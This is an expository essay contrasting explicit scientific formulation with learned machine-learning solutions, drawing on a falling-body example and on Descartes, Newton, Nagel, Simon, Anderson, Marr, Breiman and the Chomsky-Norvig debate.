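# Reductionism in scientific method and machine learning without explicit formulation

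## What it means to formulate a problem and to learn a solution

Reductionism in science means explaining a whole by its parts and how they interact. An engineer who wants to know where a cannonball will land separates the pull of gravity from the drag of the air, writes down how each acts, and calculates the path from that. Descartes made dividing problems this way a rule in the seventeenth century, and much of physics and engineering still follows it. In machine learning, by contrast, someone collects examples of a problem together with the right answers, and a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs match those answers. The resulting system often works, but often nobody can state the rule it follows. This raises the question of whether reductionism can extend to such systems, and what science loses where it can't.

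Two terms carry the contrast. An *explicit formulation* states a problem's quantities and their relations, so that anyone can derive a solution from the statement and check it. A *learned solution* is a procedure that comes from adjusting a model's parameters to examples, without anyone stating the rule the procedure follows. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put the difference in terms of representation. An ordinary scientific model has terms that stand for physical quantities, and a learned one usually has none. (They allow an exception for neuroscience, where an artificial neuron might stand for a real one.)

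### A falling body, formulated and learned

If we ignore the air, a body dropped from rest falls 4.9 metres in 1 second, 19.6 metres in 2 and 44.1 metres in 3. The formulation is s = ½gt², where s is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s² on Earth. It gives 30.6 metres for 2.5 seconds and 176.4 metres for 6 seconds, although the longest fall listed above is 3 seconds. The formula also helps us find mistakes. Doubling the time must quadruple the distance, for instance, and if a prediction is wrong, the likely causes are the value of g, the clock and the air we ignored.

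A learner gets only the three measurements. These are its *examples*, each pairing an input (a time) with the right output (a distance). Whoever does the training also picks a *model*, which is a function with some numbers left open, called *parameters*. One of the crudest models is s = wt, which has the single parameter w. If w starts at 10, the model predicts 10, 20 and 30 metres. The first prediction is much too high, the second is slightly too high and the third is much too low.

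A *loss* turns those misses into one score. A common choice is the average of the squared misses, which is 75.0 here. At w = 11 the loss drops to 55.4, so w should go up. Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression* describes the full loop, called gradient descent: compute the loss, find the direction that lowers it, move the parameters that way, and repeat until the loss barely falls. With this model the loop ends at w = 12.6, where the loss is still 43.4. More rounds won't lower it, because no straight line through the origin passes through all three points.

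A more flexible model, which joins the data points with straight lines and extends the last line past the final point, has zero loss on the examples. It still has to be tested on cases it has not seen.

| Case | Formula | Learner that joins the points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s on Earth | 30.6 m | 31.85 m |
| 6 s on Earth | 176.4 m | 117.6 m |
| 6 s on the Moon | 29.2 m | 117.6 m, until it gets new data |

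At 2.5 seconds the learner's prediction is off by 4%, which is close enough for many purposes, but at 6 seconds it is too low by a third. On the Moon, the formula needs only one new number, g = 1.62 m/s², which a single timed drop would supply, whereas the learner needs a new set of measurements. Without them, it would keep predicting the distances for Earth.

More data would fix the error at 2.5 seconds but not the one at 6. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the gap between a curve and a straight line joining two of its points as about h²/8 times the curve's second derivative, where h is the spacing of the points. For the falling body that is 9.8/8, or 1.2 metres, which is the learner's error at 2.5 seconds. With a measurement every half second, the gap shrinks to 0.3 metres. But even with measurements at every instant up to 3 seconds, the last line would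 have the curve's slope at 3 seconds, 29.4 metres per second. Extended to 6 seconds, it would give 132.3 metres, which is still 44 metres short.

Some real neural networks do much the same thing as joining dots. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on the function x² between −3 and 3. One type used ReLU units, whose output is flat up to a threshold and rises in a straight line after it. Such a network fits the curve with short straight pieces and extends the last piece beyond x = 3, so it gives roughly 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36. In another test they kept the network's size fixed and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell about eightfold while the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12, so nearly all of the gain came from putting the bends in better places. They argue that a model generalises beyond its data only when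 it computes something equivalent to the true mechanism, a claim that goes well beyond what the experiment on x² can establish. They also say that the error outside the training range grows without limit only in networks with unbounded outputs and no internal normalisation. Networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant answer instead.

### Generalisation and inductive bias

Larger systems train in the same way. Course notes from the University of Pittsburgh (2022) compare ordinary curve-fitting with neural-network training side by side. Both start with a data set and a function with open parameters, then search for the parameter values that minimize the squared errors. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The weights are the parameters. According to Buijsman and Durán,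 a typical model has millions of them and the largest have trillions.

For a case without a formula, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, including cats, frogs and ships. A network trains on some of the images and is tested on the rest. Its empirical error is the share of training images it gets wrong, and its true risk is the probability that it gets a new image wrong. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A model *generalises* when it does well on cases it has not seen. All of this assumes that the training cases and the new cases come independently from the same distribution, that is, from the same mix of cases in the same proportions.

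Even then, a perfect score on the examples does not guarantee correct answers on other inputs. Suppose a problem has ten possible inputs, each with a yes or no answer, and the learner has seen six of them. Sixteen different rules fit those six answers, one for each way of answering the other four. The learner's predictions for those four will match one rule and contain at least one error under each of the other fifteen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count as kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules for n inputs, k possible outputs and m cases seen. Any method that uses the data alone fails for most of these rules.

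So a learner has to favour some functions over others before the data arrive. Its *inductive bias* is its tendency to choose certain kinds of function when the data leave the choice open. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish a restriction, which rules functions out altogether, from a preference, which ranks those that fit equally well. The model s = wt was an example of a bad restriction.

The falling-body comparison was therefore somewhat unfair to the learner. If the learner is given the form s = wt² instead, the same training loop reaches w = 4.9 with zero loss. The learner then predicts 176.4 metres at 6 seconds, and its one parameter is half of g. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found the same dependence on the chosen form in neural networks. Their ReLU networks became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range, whatever curve they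 had fitted inside it. When the units squared their inputs instead, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Learners can find parabolas, but someone had to choose t² or the squaring units, and for the falling body that choice supplied most of the physics.

The example is also unfair in the other direction, since it has a formula to compare the learner with. Nobody has written an equation that takes the colours of 1,024 pixels and returns "cat", though a child can do the task. *How we solve problems we don’t fully understand*, an essay on a University of Illinois website, describes machine learning as curve-fitting with families of functions so complicated that nobody needs to understand the problem to choose the right family. This accurately describes the method's appeal but makes its success rather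 puzzling, because a family that can fit almost anything seems to have hardly any inductive bias. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still generalise, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports the usual explanation, a built-in preference for simple functions.

### When the cases change

The assumption of a single distribution often fails in practice. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it is used on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, lists covariate shift, label shift and concept shift as the three main kinds. The simpler division in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) is enough for the falling body. In the first kind of shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and output stays the same, as in the six-second fall, where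 only the time is longer. In the second, the relation itself changes, as it does on the Moon, where a body falls 7.3 metres in 3 seconds instead of 44.1.

However, the formulation determines which of these describes the Moon. If it includes g as a quantity, the Moon is only another input value, and the relation s = ½gt² is unchanged. The learner's data had no column for g, so for the learner the relation between t and s is different on the Moon. A good formulation represents such a difference as a new input value, and this may be the most useful thing that the learner lacks.

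Buijsman and Durán report a case with higher stakes, in which Rasp and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to replace a computationally demanding part of a climate model. The network was accurate on the test cases but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 degrees above those in training. This is a problem because the tool was meant for studying a warming climate. Testing did not reveal the failure because the test cases were like the training cases and covered only the same range.

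### Three senses of reductionism

People who argue about reductionism often mean different things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes three meanings. Ontological reductionism is the claim that an organism consists only of molecules and their interactions. Methodological reductionism is the research strategy of explaining a whole by studying its parts and how they interact, which in biology means working at the lowest level possible. Epistemic reductionism concerns bodies of knowledge. Its best-known form is theory reduction, the derivation of one theory's laws from those of a more basic theory, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel analysed in 1961.

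None of these straightforwardly entails another. Most biologists accept that organisms consist of molecules, but some of them doubt that studying molecules is the best way to understand a given organism. William Wimsatt, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argued that research that examines only the lowest level has systematic blind spots.

The gap between the ontological claim and the method is unusually clear in a trained network. Nobody disputes that the network consists of a list of numbers and some arithmetic, and its owner can print every number and repeat every step. Biologists have no such access to a cell. Yet it remains open whether the list, or any study of its parts, will explain why the network gives the answers it does. The dispute about machine learning is therefore mainly about method. Theory reduction is at issue only when someone asks whether regularities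 in training follow from more basic laws.

### Three questions about method

Some learned solutions can be restated as explicit formulations. The solution found by the learner that joins the points can be stated in one sentence, though that sentence isn't the law of falling bodies. Nobody knows in advance whether the solution learned by a network with a billion weights can be restated this way. David Marr, who studied vision, warned in 1977 that some problems may have no description simpler than the interacting processes that solve them. The most direct evidence comes from training networks on problems whose law researchers already know, such as planetary orbits, and checking whether the networks have learned it. Researchers can also take a trained network apart and try to identify what each piece computes.

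Laws might explain the process of learning even where the finished network is hard to restate explicitly, much as the gas laws predict pressure without following any one molecule. The relevant laws are theorems about what learners can and cannot do, and regularities that hold across many training runs, such as a steady fall in error as the data grow.

The evidence on whether scientists who use learned solutions still understand their subject is more historical. It includes what happened to fields such as weather forecasting when learned models arrived, how such models fail in use, and how scientists work once they have them. Philosophers disagree about what to expect. According to Buijsman and Durán, Srećković and colleagues hold that a model which finds only correlations can predict but cannot give causal explanations. Emily Sullivan, in an abstract reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh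 notes, argues that understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not by the model's complexity or opacity. If she is right, scientists could learn a good deal about a subject from a network whose solution nobody has managed to restate.

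## The scientific programme of dividing and formulating problems

Scientists divided problems into parts long before anyone wrote the practice down as a method. Descartes set out four rules for it in *Discourse on the Method* (1637). The first was to accept nothing as true unless it was too clear to doubt. The second was to divide each difficulty into as many parts as possible, and as many as its solution needed. The third was to start with the simplest objects and work up to the complex ones, assuming an order even where the objects had none of their own. The fourth was to make lists so complete that nothing could be missing.

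The introduction to a modern translation, *Discourse on Method*, notes that Descartes lists these rules without elaboration, and he never explains where to divide a problem. His confidence that every problem can be divided came from geometry. Geometers reach hard results through long chains of easy steps, and he writes that this led him to imagine that everything people can know is connected in the same way. He also reports that he practised the rules on mathematical problems for a few months, with great success. That is some evidence that the rules work in mathematics, but mathematics is where he got the idea.

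Newton's version leaves more room for experiment. He set it out in Query 31, one of the open questions at the end of *Opticks*. The first edition appeared in 1704, but according to the biographical entry *Newton, Isaac*, this query first appeared in the Latin translation of 1706, under a different number. Analysis comes first and goes from compounds to their ingredients, from motions to the forces that produce them and from effects to causes. Synthesis then takes those causes as principles and uses them to explain the phenomena. In his own example, Newton found by analysis that rays of light differ from the outset in colour and in how far they bend, and he could then use those differences to explain other things about light.

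Newton asks for less certainty than Descartes. He concedes that induction from experiments doesn't prove a general conclusion, but he knows of no better way to argue about nature, and if an exception turns up later, one restates the conclusion to include it. He also says it would be "a very great step" to derive two or three principles of motion from phenomena and then show how the behaviour of all bodies follows from them, even if nobody knew the causes of the principles. Gravity was such a principle. An explicit formulation can therefore rest on something unexplained, as long as someone can state it and derive the rest from it.

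The mathematician George Pólya turned similar habits into advice for students in *How to Solve It* (1945). His four steps are to understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out while checking each step, and look back over the result. A student who can't find a plan might divide the problem, either by solving part of it or by keeping one part of the condition and dropping the rest.

Pólya's advice assumes that a problem has an unknown, some data and a condition connecting them. For the falling body, the unknown is the distance, the data are the time and g, and the condition is the law. Recognising a cat in a photograph also involves data and an unknown, but nobody can write down the condition. A person can still look back at the result and see whether the picture shows a cat, but they can't check the steps that led to the answer, because there is no argument.

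### Deriving one theory from another

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel asks what it takes to show that one body of knowledge follows from another. He begins with easy cases, such as the derivation of Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's mechanics. Both use the same concepts, such as distance and time, so the derivation raises no puzzle about meaning. In the hard cases, the theory to be reduced has a term that the more basic theory lacks. Nagel's main example is temperature. The principles of mechanics contain terms for mass, velocity and force but not for temperature, so it's unclear how any law about temperature could follow from them.

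The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* quotes his answer, which has two conditions. *Connectability* requires an extra assumption, usually called a bridge law, that relates the missing term to terms already in the basic theory. *Derivability* requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the basic theory and the bridge law.

The gas law illustrates both conditions. Its derivation starts with N molecules of mass m in a cubic box of side L and volume V. It assumes that the molecules are tiny and perfectly elastic, and that they exert forces only when they collide.

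1. A molecule that hits a wall at speed vₓ and bounces straight back gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ.
2. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/vₓ, so its average force on the wall is mvₓ²/L.
3. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure, p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where the angle brackets mean an average.
4. The molecules favour no direction, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩. The mean kinetic energy ⟨E⟩ is ½m⟨v²⟩, and therefore pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.

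So far the mechanical result doesn't involve temperature. Experiments on gases had separately led to the Boyle-Charles law, which in modern notation is pV = NkT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The two equations agree if ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT. Substituting this bridge law into the mechanical result gives pV = NkT. For one mole of gas (6.02 × 10²³ molecules) at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, the formula gives a volume of 22.4 litres, very close to what chemists measure for common gases.

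The bridge law is chosen to make the two equations match, which would be cheating if the law had no other consequences. But it also fixes how fast the molecules must move, about 490 metres per second for nitrogen at 0 °C, and experimenters can check that speed by other means.

The derivation, which is the best-known reduction in physics, also explains a whole by its parts without specifying what any particular part is doing. Nagel points out that nobody can find out the position and velocity of every molecule, so the usual methods of mechanics don't apply. Physicists add a statistical assumption instead. They divide the possible positions and velocities into small, equal cells and assume that a molecule is equally likely to be in any of them, with some qualifications about the total energy.

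Real reductions are also seldom exact. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with height, which strictly contradicts Galileo's constant g. Over a fall of 44.1 metres, g changes by about 14 parts in a million, which hardly matters, but Newton's theory still implies a slightly corrected version of Galileo's law rather than the law itself.

Nagel's two conditions for reduction depend on a more basic one, that the axioms, hypotheses and experimental laws on both sides be explicitly formulated statements whose terms have fixed meanings. He calls this an ideal and admits that working science rarely meets it in full. A learned solution falls far short of it, since most of its parameters have no stated meaning. The laws of heat had already been put into words when Maxwell and Boltzmann derived some of them from mechanics, but someone would have to restate a trained network's solution before Nagel's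 account could apply to it.

### When division works

Nagel gives the conditions for a finished reduction, but not the conditions under which a problem can be divided. Herbert Simon shows why these matter in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly must expect to go through half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 trials. Both safes have ten parts, but Descartes's rule about dividing difficulties helps only with the defective one, because there the burglar can solve each part separately and know that it is solved.

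Few real systems separate as cleanly as the dials, but Simon's main idea is that many come close. In these systems, which he calls *nearly decomposable*, interactions within each subsystem are strong, and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. As a result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, through something like an average.

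His illustration is a building with perfect outer insulation, good insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and the cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in one room and at 20 and 0 in the other. Heat passes a hundred times more readily through a partition than through the wall between the rooms, and each cubicle's temperature moves towards that of the other cubicle in its room at one degree an hour for every degree of difference. After three hours the cubicles in each room agree to within about 0.1 degrees, but one room is at 19.9 degrees and the other at 10.1. The gap between the rooms takes about ten days to shrink below one degree. For most of that time, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the building's temperature. If heat passed through the wall as readily as through the partitions,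 there would hardly be a period when each room had its own uniform temperature.

Simon acknowledges that vanishingly few conceivable systems have this property, yet he finds it everywhere, in molecules, firms and economies. Even in his account, economies need an exception for household consumption, which is strongly linked to most industries. He explains why the property should be common with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he is interrupted before finishing. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption undoes only the one in progress. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives closer to 2,000, but the conclusion still holds. Complex systems are more likely to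 have had time to form if they form through stable intermediate stages, so many such systems should exist.

The story is plausible for cells and organisations, but it supports only a general expectation, not a conclusion about any particular system. Simon also sees a selection effect that could undermine his survey. If some important systems are complex without dividing into levels, they may "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than people have. In that case the world would look nearly decomposable to scientists partly because they had missed the systems that aren't. He thinks his evolutionary argument is at least half the truth but doesn't settle whether it is the whole truth.

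Simon's result is also limited to systems that a fixed table of interaction strengths can describe. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. In the building, doubling a temperature difference doubles the flow of heat, so a weak link always has a weak effect. In a chaotic system, a small disturbance can grow until it dominates, so a scientist can't safely ignore a weak link between two parts.

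Simon connects this with how simply a structure can be described. A structure with repetition has a description shorter than itself, and he regards the task of science as using the world's redundancy to describe the world simply. The falling body from the previous section, for example, covers 4.9 metres in the first second, 14.7 in the next and 24.5 in the one after, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 5. One can replace the whole list with a rule for getting from each entry to the next. But if no part of a structure can be inferred from any other, the structure is, in Simon's words, "its own simplest description", and one can only exhibit it.

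### Whether the parts give back the whole

The physicist Philip Anderson accepted only one of the two halves of Newton's method. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) agrees that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denies that anyone can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He calls the claim he accepts reductionist and the one he rejects constructionist, and he thinks physicists move from one to the other without noticing.

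Anderson argues from molecules of increasing size. Ammonia has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, and chemists draw it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same for the pyramid and its inverted form, so no unchanging state of the molecule can be just one of the two. Ammonia instead turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and he reports that nobody had seen it invert at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules from living things, with about 40 atoms, never invert. In a large crystal, the equivalent change would not happen within the age of the universe.

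The same laws govern every object in this series, yet the larger ones have a lasting shape or handedness that the laws do not single out, which physicists call broken symmetry. Anderson challenges the reader to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics without first thinking of the pyramid, and says that the new properties of larger systems can be much harder to imagine. His best example is superconductivity, in which some materials lose all electrical resistance when cold. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had all the laws they needed.

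That delay is good evidence that knowing the laws isn't enough to find the explanation. It's weaker evidence that wholes can't be derived from their parts, since physicists eventually explained superconductivity without a new fundamental law. They had lacked an idea of what large numbers of electrons do together. The gas law is similar, because someone studying only the mechanics of molecules would have had little reason to introduce temperature. Newton's synthesis still seems useful for checking an explanation, but it doesn't seem to be a reliable way to find one.

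Anderson also makes a more technical argument. The sharp changes of state he discusses exist, strictly speaking, only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles. To build them up from the laws, a physicist with a computer would first have to work out how an infinite number of particles behave, and only then carry the answer over to a real, finite piece of matter. A reductionist could answer that a large enough simulation of a finite system will behave almost as the limit describes. That may be true, but the physicist would still need the missing concept to recognise what the simulation was doing.

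Anderson expected synthesis to be "all but impossible", but he still thought analysis could be fruitful in all kinds of ways, and he cited the reduction of genetics to biochemistry as an example. Simon had reached much the same position ten years earlier when he wrote that an in-principle reductionist may be a pragmatic holist. Their view suits trained networks well, since researchers understand the arithmetic at the lowest level but lack an equivalent of the pyramid, some concept between the arithmetic and the behaviour.

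### One function, many mechanisms

Another objection, called *multiple realizability*, is that things of the same kind can have quite different parts. Some clocks keep time with a pendulum and others with a quartz crystal, and no statement about pendulums or crystals explains what makes both of them clocks. The usual philosophical example is pain. If humans and octopuses can both feel pain, but through different neural mechanisms, then no single bridge law links "pain" to a term in neuroscience. Connectability would then fail, even though both animals consist entirely of ordinary matter.

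Reductionists can reply that temperature, like pain, has different physical bases in different systems. In an ideal gas it corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, but the radiation inside a hot furnace has a temperature and contains no molecules. Few people would conclude that the gas law cannot be reduced. Nagel's postulate covers only ideal gases, and he notes that physicists add different assumptions to Newton's laws for gases, liquids and solids. By the same reasoning, scientists could use one bridge law for human pain and another for octopus pain.

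A less convincing reply is that pain is one state in humans or another in octopuses, and so on. Such a list can always match the facts, but it doesn't explain why its members belong together. Ribeiro (2019), in *Nagel's reduction theory revisited*, quotes a philosopher who once identified psychological states with the states of a Turing machine (an idealised computer), or with either-or combinations of them, but later thought this view essentially wrong and blamed it on a reductionist outlook.

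Separate bridge laws seem to be enough for the practical method. A biologist can study the octopus's nervous system part by part whether or not the results apply to humans. But the objection does show that one can formulate a problem without explaining something by its parts, and vice versa. For example, someone can say exactly what a clock does without mentioning a pendulum, or know every part of a mechanism without realising that it is a clock.

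### Marr's two types of theory

David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, bases his account of the field on dividing the solution of an information-processing problem into two parts. The first is a *theory* of what is being computed and why. The second is an *algorithm* for computing it, and the choice of algorithm usually depends on the hardware.

Marr illustrates this with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. For N samples x₀, x₁ and so on, the amount of the wave with k cycles is Xₖ = Σ xₙe^(−2πikn/N), where the sum runs over all the samples and i is the square root of −1. This formula defines what to compute. Applying it directly to 1,024 samples takes about a million multiplications. The Fast Fourier Transform, an algorithm that reuses intermediate results, needs roughly ten thousand steps, and an optical device can get the transform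 from the behaviour of light. These methods share almost no parts, but they all carry out the same computation. Marr adds that Shmuel Winograd's still faster algorithm did not improve the understanding of Fourier analysis.

When a problem separates like this, Marr says it has a *Type 1* theory. He values such theories because, like results in mathematics, they never have to be established again. A goal alone is not a theory of this type. "Take the opponent's king" defines success in chess, but in Marr's view it hardly describes the computation that a player needs. The loss in machine learning is also only a goal, since it can score every answer a network gives without anyone having said how to get from the input to the answer.

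Marr saw no reason why every problem should have a Type 1 theory. Some problems yield only to many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and he calls an account of this kind a *Type 2* theory. His phrase is nearly the same as the one Simon had used 15 years earlier for a structure without redundancy. Marr's candidate was protein folding, in which a long chain of amino acids settles into a particular shape. Only a few of the possible interactions along the chain matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and they change as the chain moves. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out. If most of them are crucial at some stage, every such theory will fail. Marr observed that the most promising work of his day used brute force, simulating the amino acids and their surroundings in detail until the chain came to rest. (Decades later, learned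 models became very good at predicting the final shape.)

In a footnote he qualifies the division by treating it as a spectrum. He writes that physics is often naturally modular, so that electrical interactions, for instance, are normally independent of gravitational ones, but that other processes involve several interactions of roughly equal importance at once. This is close to Simon's condition for near-decomposability, and it suggests that a problem moves towards Type 2 as the interactions between its parts become too strong to ignore.

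Marr's examples from vision show how hard it is to place a problem on that spectrum. Béla Julesz had proposed a clean theory that people can tell two visual textures apart only if certain simple statistics of the patterns differ. It fitted a lot of data, but Julesz himself found patterns that people couldn't distinguish even though their statistics differed. Marr's own explanation used a collection of rather messy grouping processes, which he considered less attractive but probably closer to what happens. He suspected that English grammar might be similar, with the linguists' abstract theory of syntax only approximating a set of processes that are "all the theory that there is".

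Marr thought it equally important to recognise the opposite danger of settling for a Type 2 theory when a Type 1 theory exists. He warns that one can never be quite sure a problem has no Type 1 theory, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A large program that solves the problem doesn't show this either, since the decisions that would reveal a simple theory may be hidden among all the small ones that went into writing the program. For that reason he judges a Type 2 theory mainly by its performance, and he is scathing about programs that have neither a theory nor good results.

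A successful learned solution passes Marr's test of performance, but it isn't yet a Type 2 theory, because someone proposing such a theory can at least name the processes and say what each one does. Its success also doesn't show what type of problem it has solved. The learner that joined the points for a falling body did tolerably well at 2.5 seconds, and that problem has a very clean Type 1 theory. A student who saw only the learner's line segments might easily have concluded that no simple law governs falling.

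Works like these can establish that the classic method requires someone to be able to state what is to be computed, and requires parts that interact weakly or regularly enough for people to study them separately. Arguments about method cannot establish which problems meet those requirements. Researchers can at least test Simon's condition by measuring how strongly a system's parts affect one another. Marr had no such measurements for a folding protein, and he offered protein folding only as a promising candidate.

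## The case for learning without a formulation, and the replies

Marr would accept a solution without a clean theory only where he thought no such theory existed. Other writers have defended such solutions more enthusiastically. Their reasons differ, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Skills nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi was writing about human knowledge, but his point also applies to programming. If programmers can only write down rules that someone can state, they can't program a skill by hand when nobody can state its rules. Machine learning avoids this difficulty because it needs examples of the skill instead of a description, and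 people can supply examples, such as labelled photographs of cats, without explaining how they recognise a cat.

This is a good reason to use learned solutions, but it doesn't show that the skills have no rules. Someone who lacks a skill may be able to work out rules that a skilled person can't state. Cyclists can't say how they keep their balance, for example, but engineers have written equations for the motion of a bicycle.

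### Judging models by their predictions

The statistician Leo Breiman returned to university life after 13 years as a consultant, impatient with academic statistics. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes nature as a black box that turns input variables, x, into a response, y, and identifies two cultures among the people who study such boxes. Data modellers assume a form for the contents, such as y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on plus random noise, and use the data to estimate the b's. Algorithmic modellers treat the contents as unknown and look for any function of x that predicts y well on cases held back from training. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

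Breiman's argument against assumed models starts from the truism that conclusions drawn from fitting a model are about the model, and apply to nature only as far as the model resembles it. Standard tests are poor at detecting a bad resemblance. When Breiman made up data with seven input variables and a known amount of curvature, the tests accepted a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Many models may also fit equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of these sets will usually come within 1% of the best but lead to quite different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman concludes that the natural test of a model is its accuracy on cases it hasn't seen.

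His best example uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. He compared logistic regression, a standard data model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Each tree learns from a random sample of the patients and considers a random subset of the variables at each branch.

| Prediction method | Error on held-back patients |
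|---|---|
| Assume everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 | 14.3% |

The coefficients of the logistic regression made variables 7 and 11 look the most important, but a model with only those two did worse than predicting that every patient survives. To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose. This picked out variables 12 and 17, which carry much the same information. He argues from this that a model nobody can read may still give more reliable information about nature than a readable one.

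However, logistic regression did nearly as well as the forest once it had variable 12, with a difference of about two patients in 155. Its assumed form was adequate, but it had lacked a good way to find the right variable. The example therefore supports testing on held-back cases more than it supports giving up data models, and Breiman says he isn't against them as such. Bradley Efron, one of the statisticians who replied in the same issue, also questioned the result about variable importance. He and a colleague had resampled the same data and found variable 12 or 17 important 60% of the time, but variable 19 important 59% of the time. Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to choose favourable examples or to put less effort into the old method.

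In his reply, David Cox somewhat reluctantly accepts that a black box may be best for flood warnings or short-term economic forecasts, where future cases resemble past ones. But people often want predictions for different conditions. Cox asks what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Held-back patients can't test an answer, since they all lived with the usual number of X-rays. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman’s “Statistical Modeling”* (2020), Judea Pearl recalls that he first read Breiman as separating models that describe data from models of what causes them, although the word "cause" didn't appear. Cox's question needs a causal model. Breiman could still answer that a causal model with the wrong form would also get the effect of fewer X-rays wrong, and that accuracy on known cases is at least a check on the model.

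Breiman's consulting work also shows that a good predictor may contain a lot of subject knowledge. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments each compound breaks into. Breiman's team studied the signs of chlorine in such spectra and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A decision tree built from 25,000 known compounds, using a selection of those questions, was right about 95% of the time. Nobody wrote the tree's rule by hand, but it was limited to questions written by people who had studied the chemistry.

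### Statistics and the theory of language

Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made a similar case for language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. They reasoned that language has too many particular facts for a short theory to capture, and that the web already contains vast numbers of examples of its use.

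In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig gives an example from spelling. In a trillion words of English text, the rule "I before E" is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" reduces this to 75%, because words like "science" and "society" make "cie" almost three times as common as "cei". Norvig says that a table of probabilities for all four-letter sequences could be far more accurate, but admits that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

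The linguist Noam Chomsky had attacked this kind of success at a symposium at MIT in 2011. He said researchers were counting the approximation of "unanalyzed data" as a success, and that he knew of nothing like this in the history of science. He thought science should look for the underlying principles. He had made a similar comparison with physics in a lecture the year before. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* quotes that lecture, then sides, on the whole, with Norvig.

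Some of Chomsky's objections are about what statistical models can do, and Norvig answers these well. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that the verb in "she never fiddles" still agrees with "she" however many times a speaker puts "ever" between "never" and "fiddles". A model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words can't use "she" to predict the verb once there are enough "evers". Norvig agrees, but replies that the objection applies only to models of that kind, and that one can also attach probabilities to grammars that build whole sentences as trees.

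Chomsky also offered the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse. He argued that neither had ever occurred, yet only one is grammatical. Pereira trained a statistical model on newspapers and found that it made the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and only books from 1800 to 1954, so that Chomsky's sentence couldn't be in the data, and got a ratio of about 10,000. Such models evidently learn something about grammar from sentences with different words.

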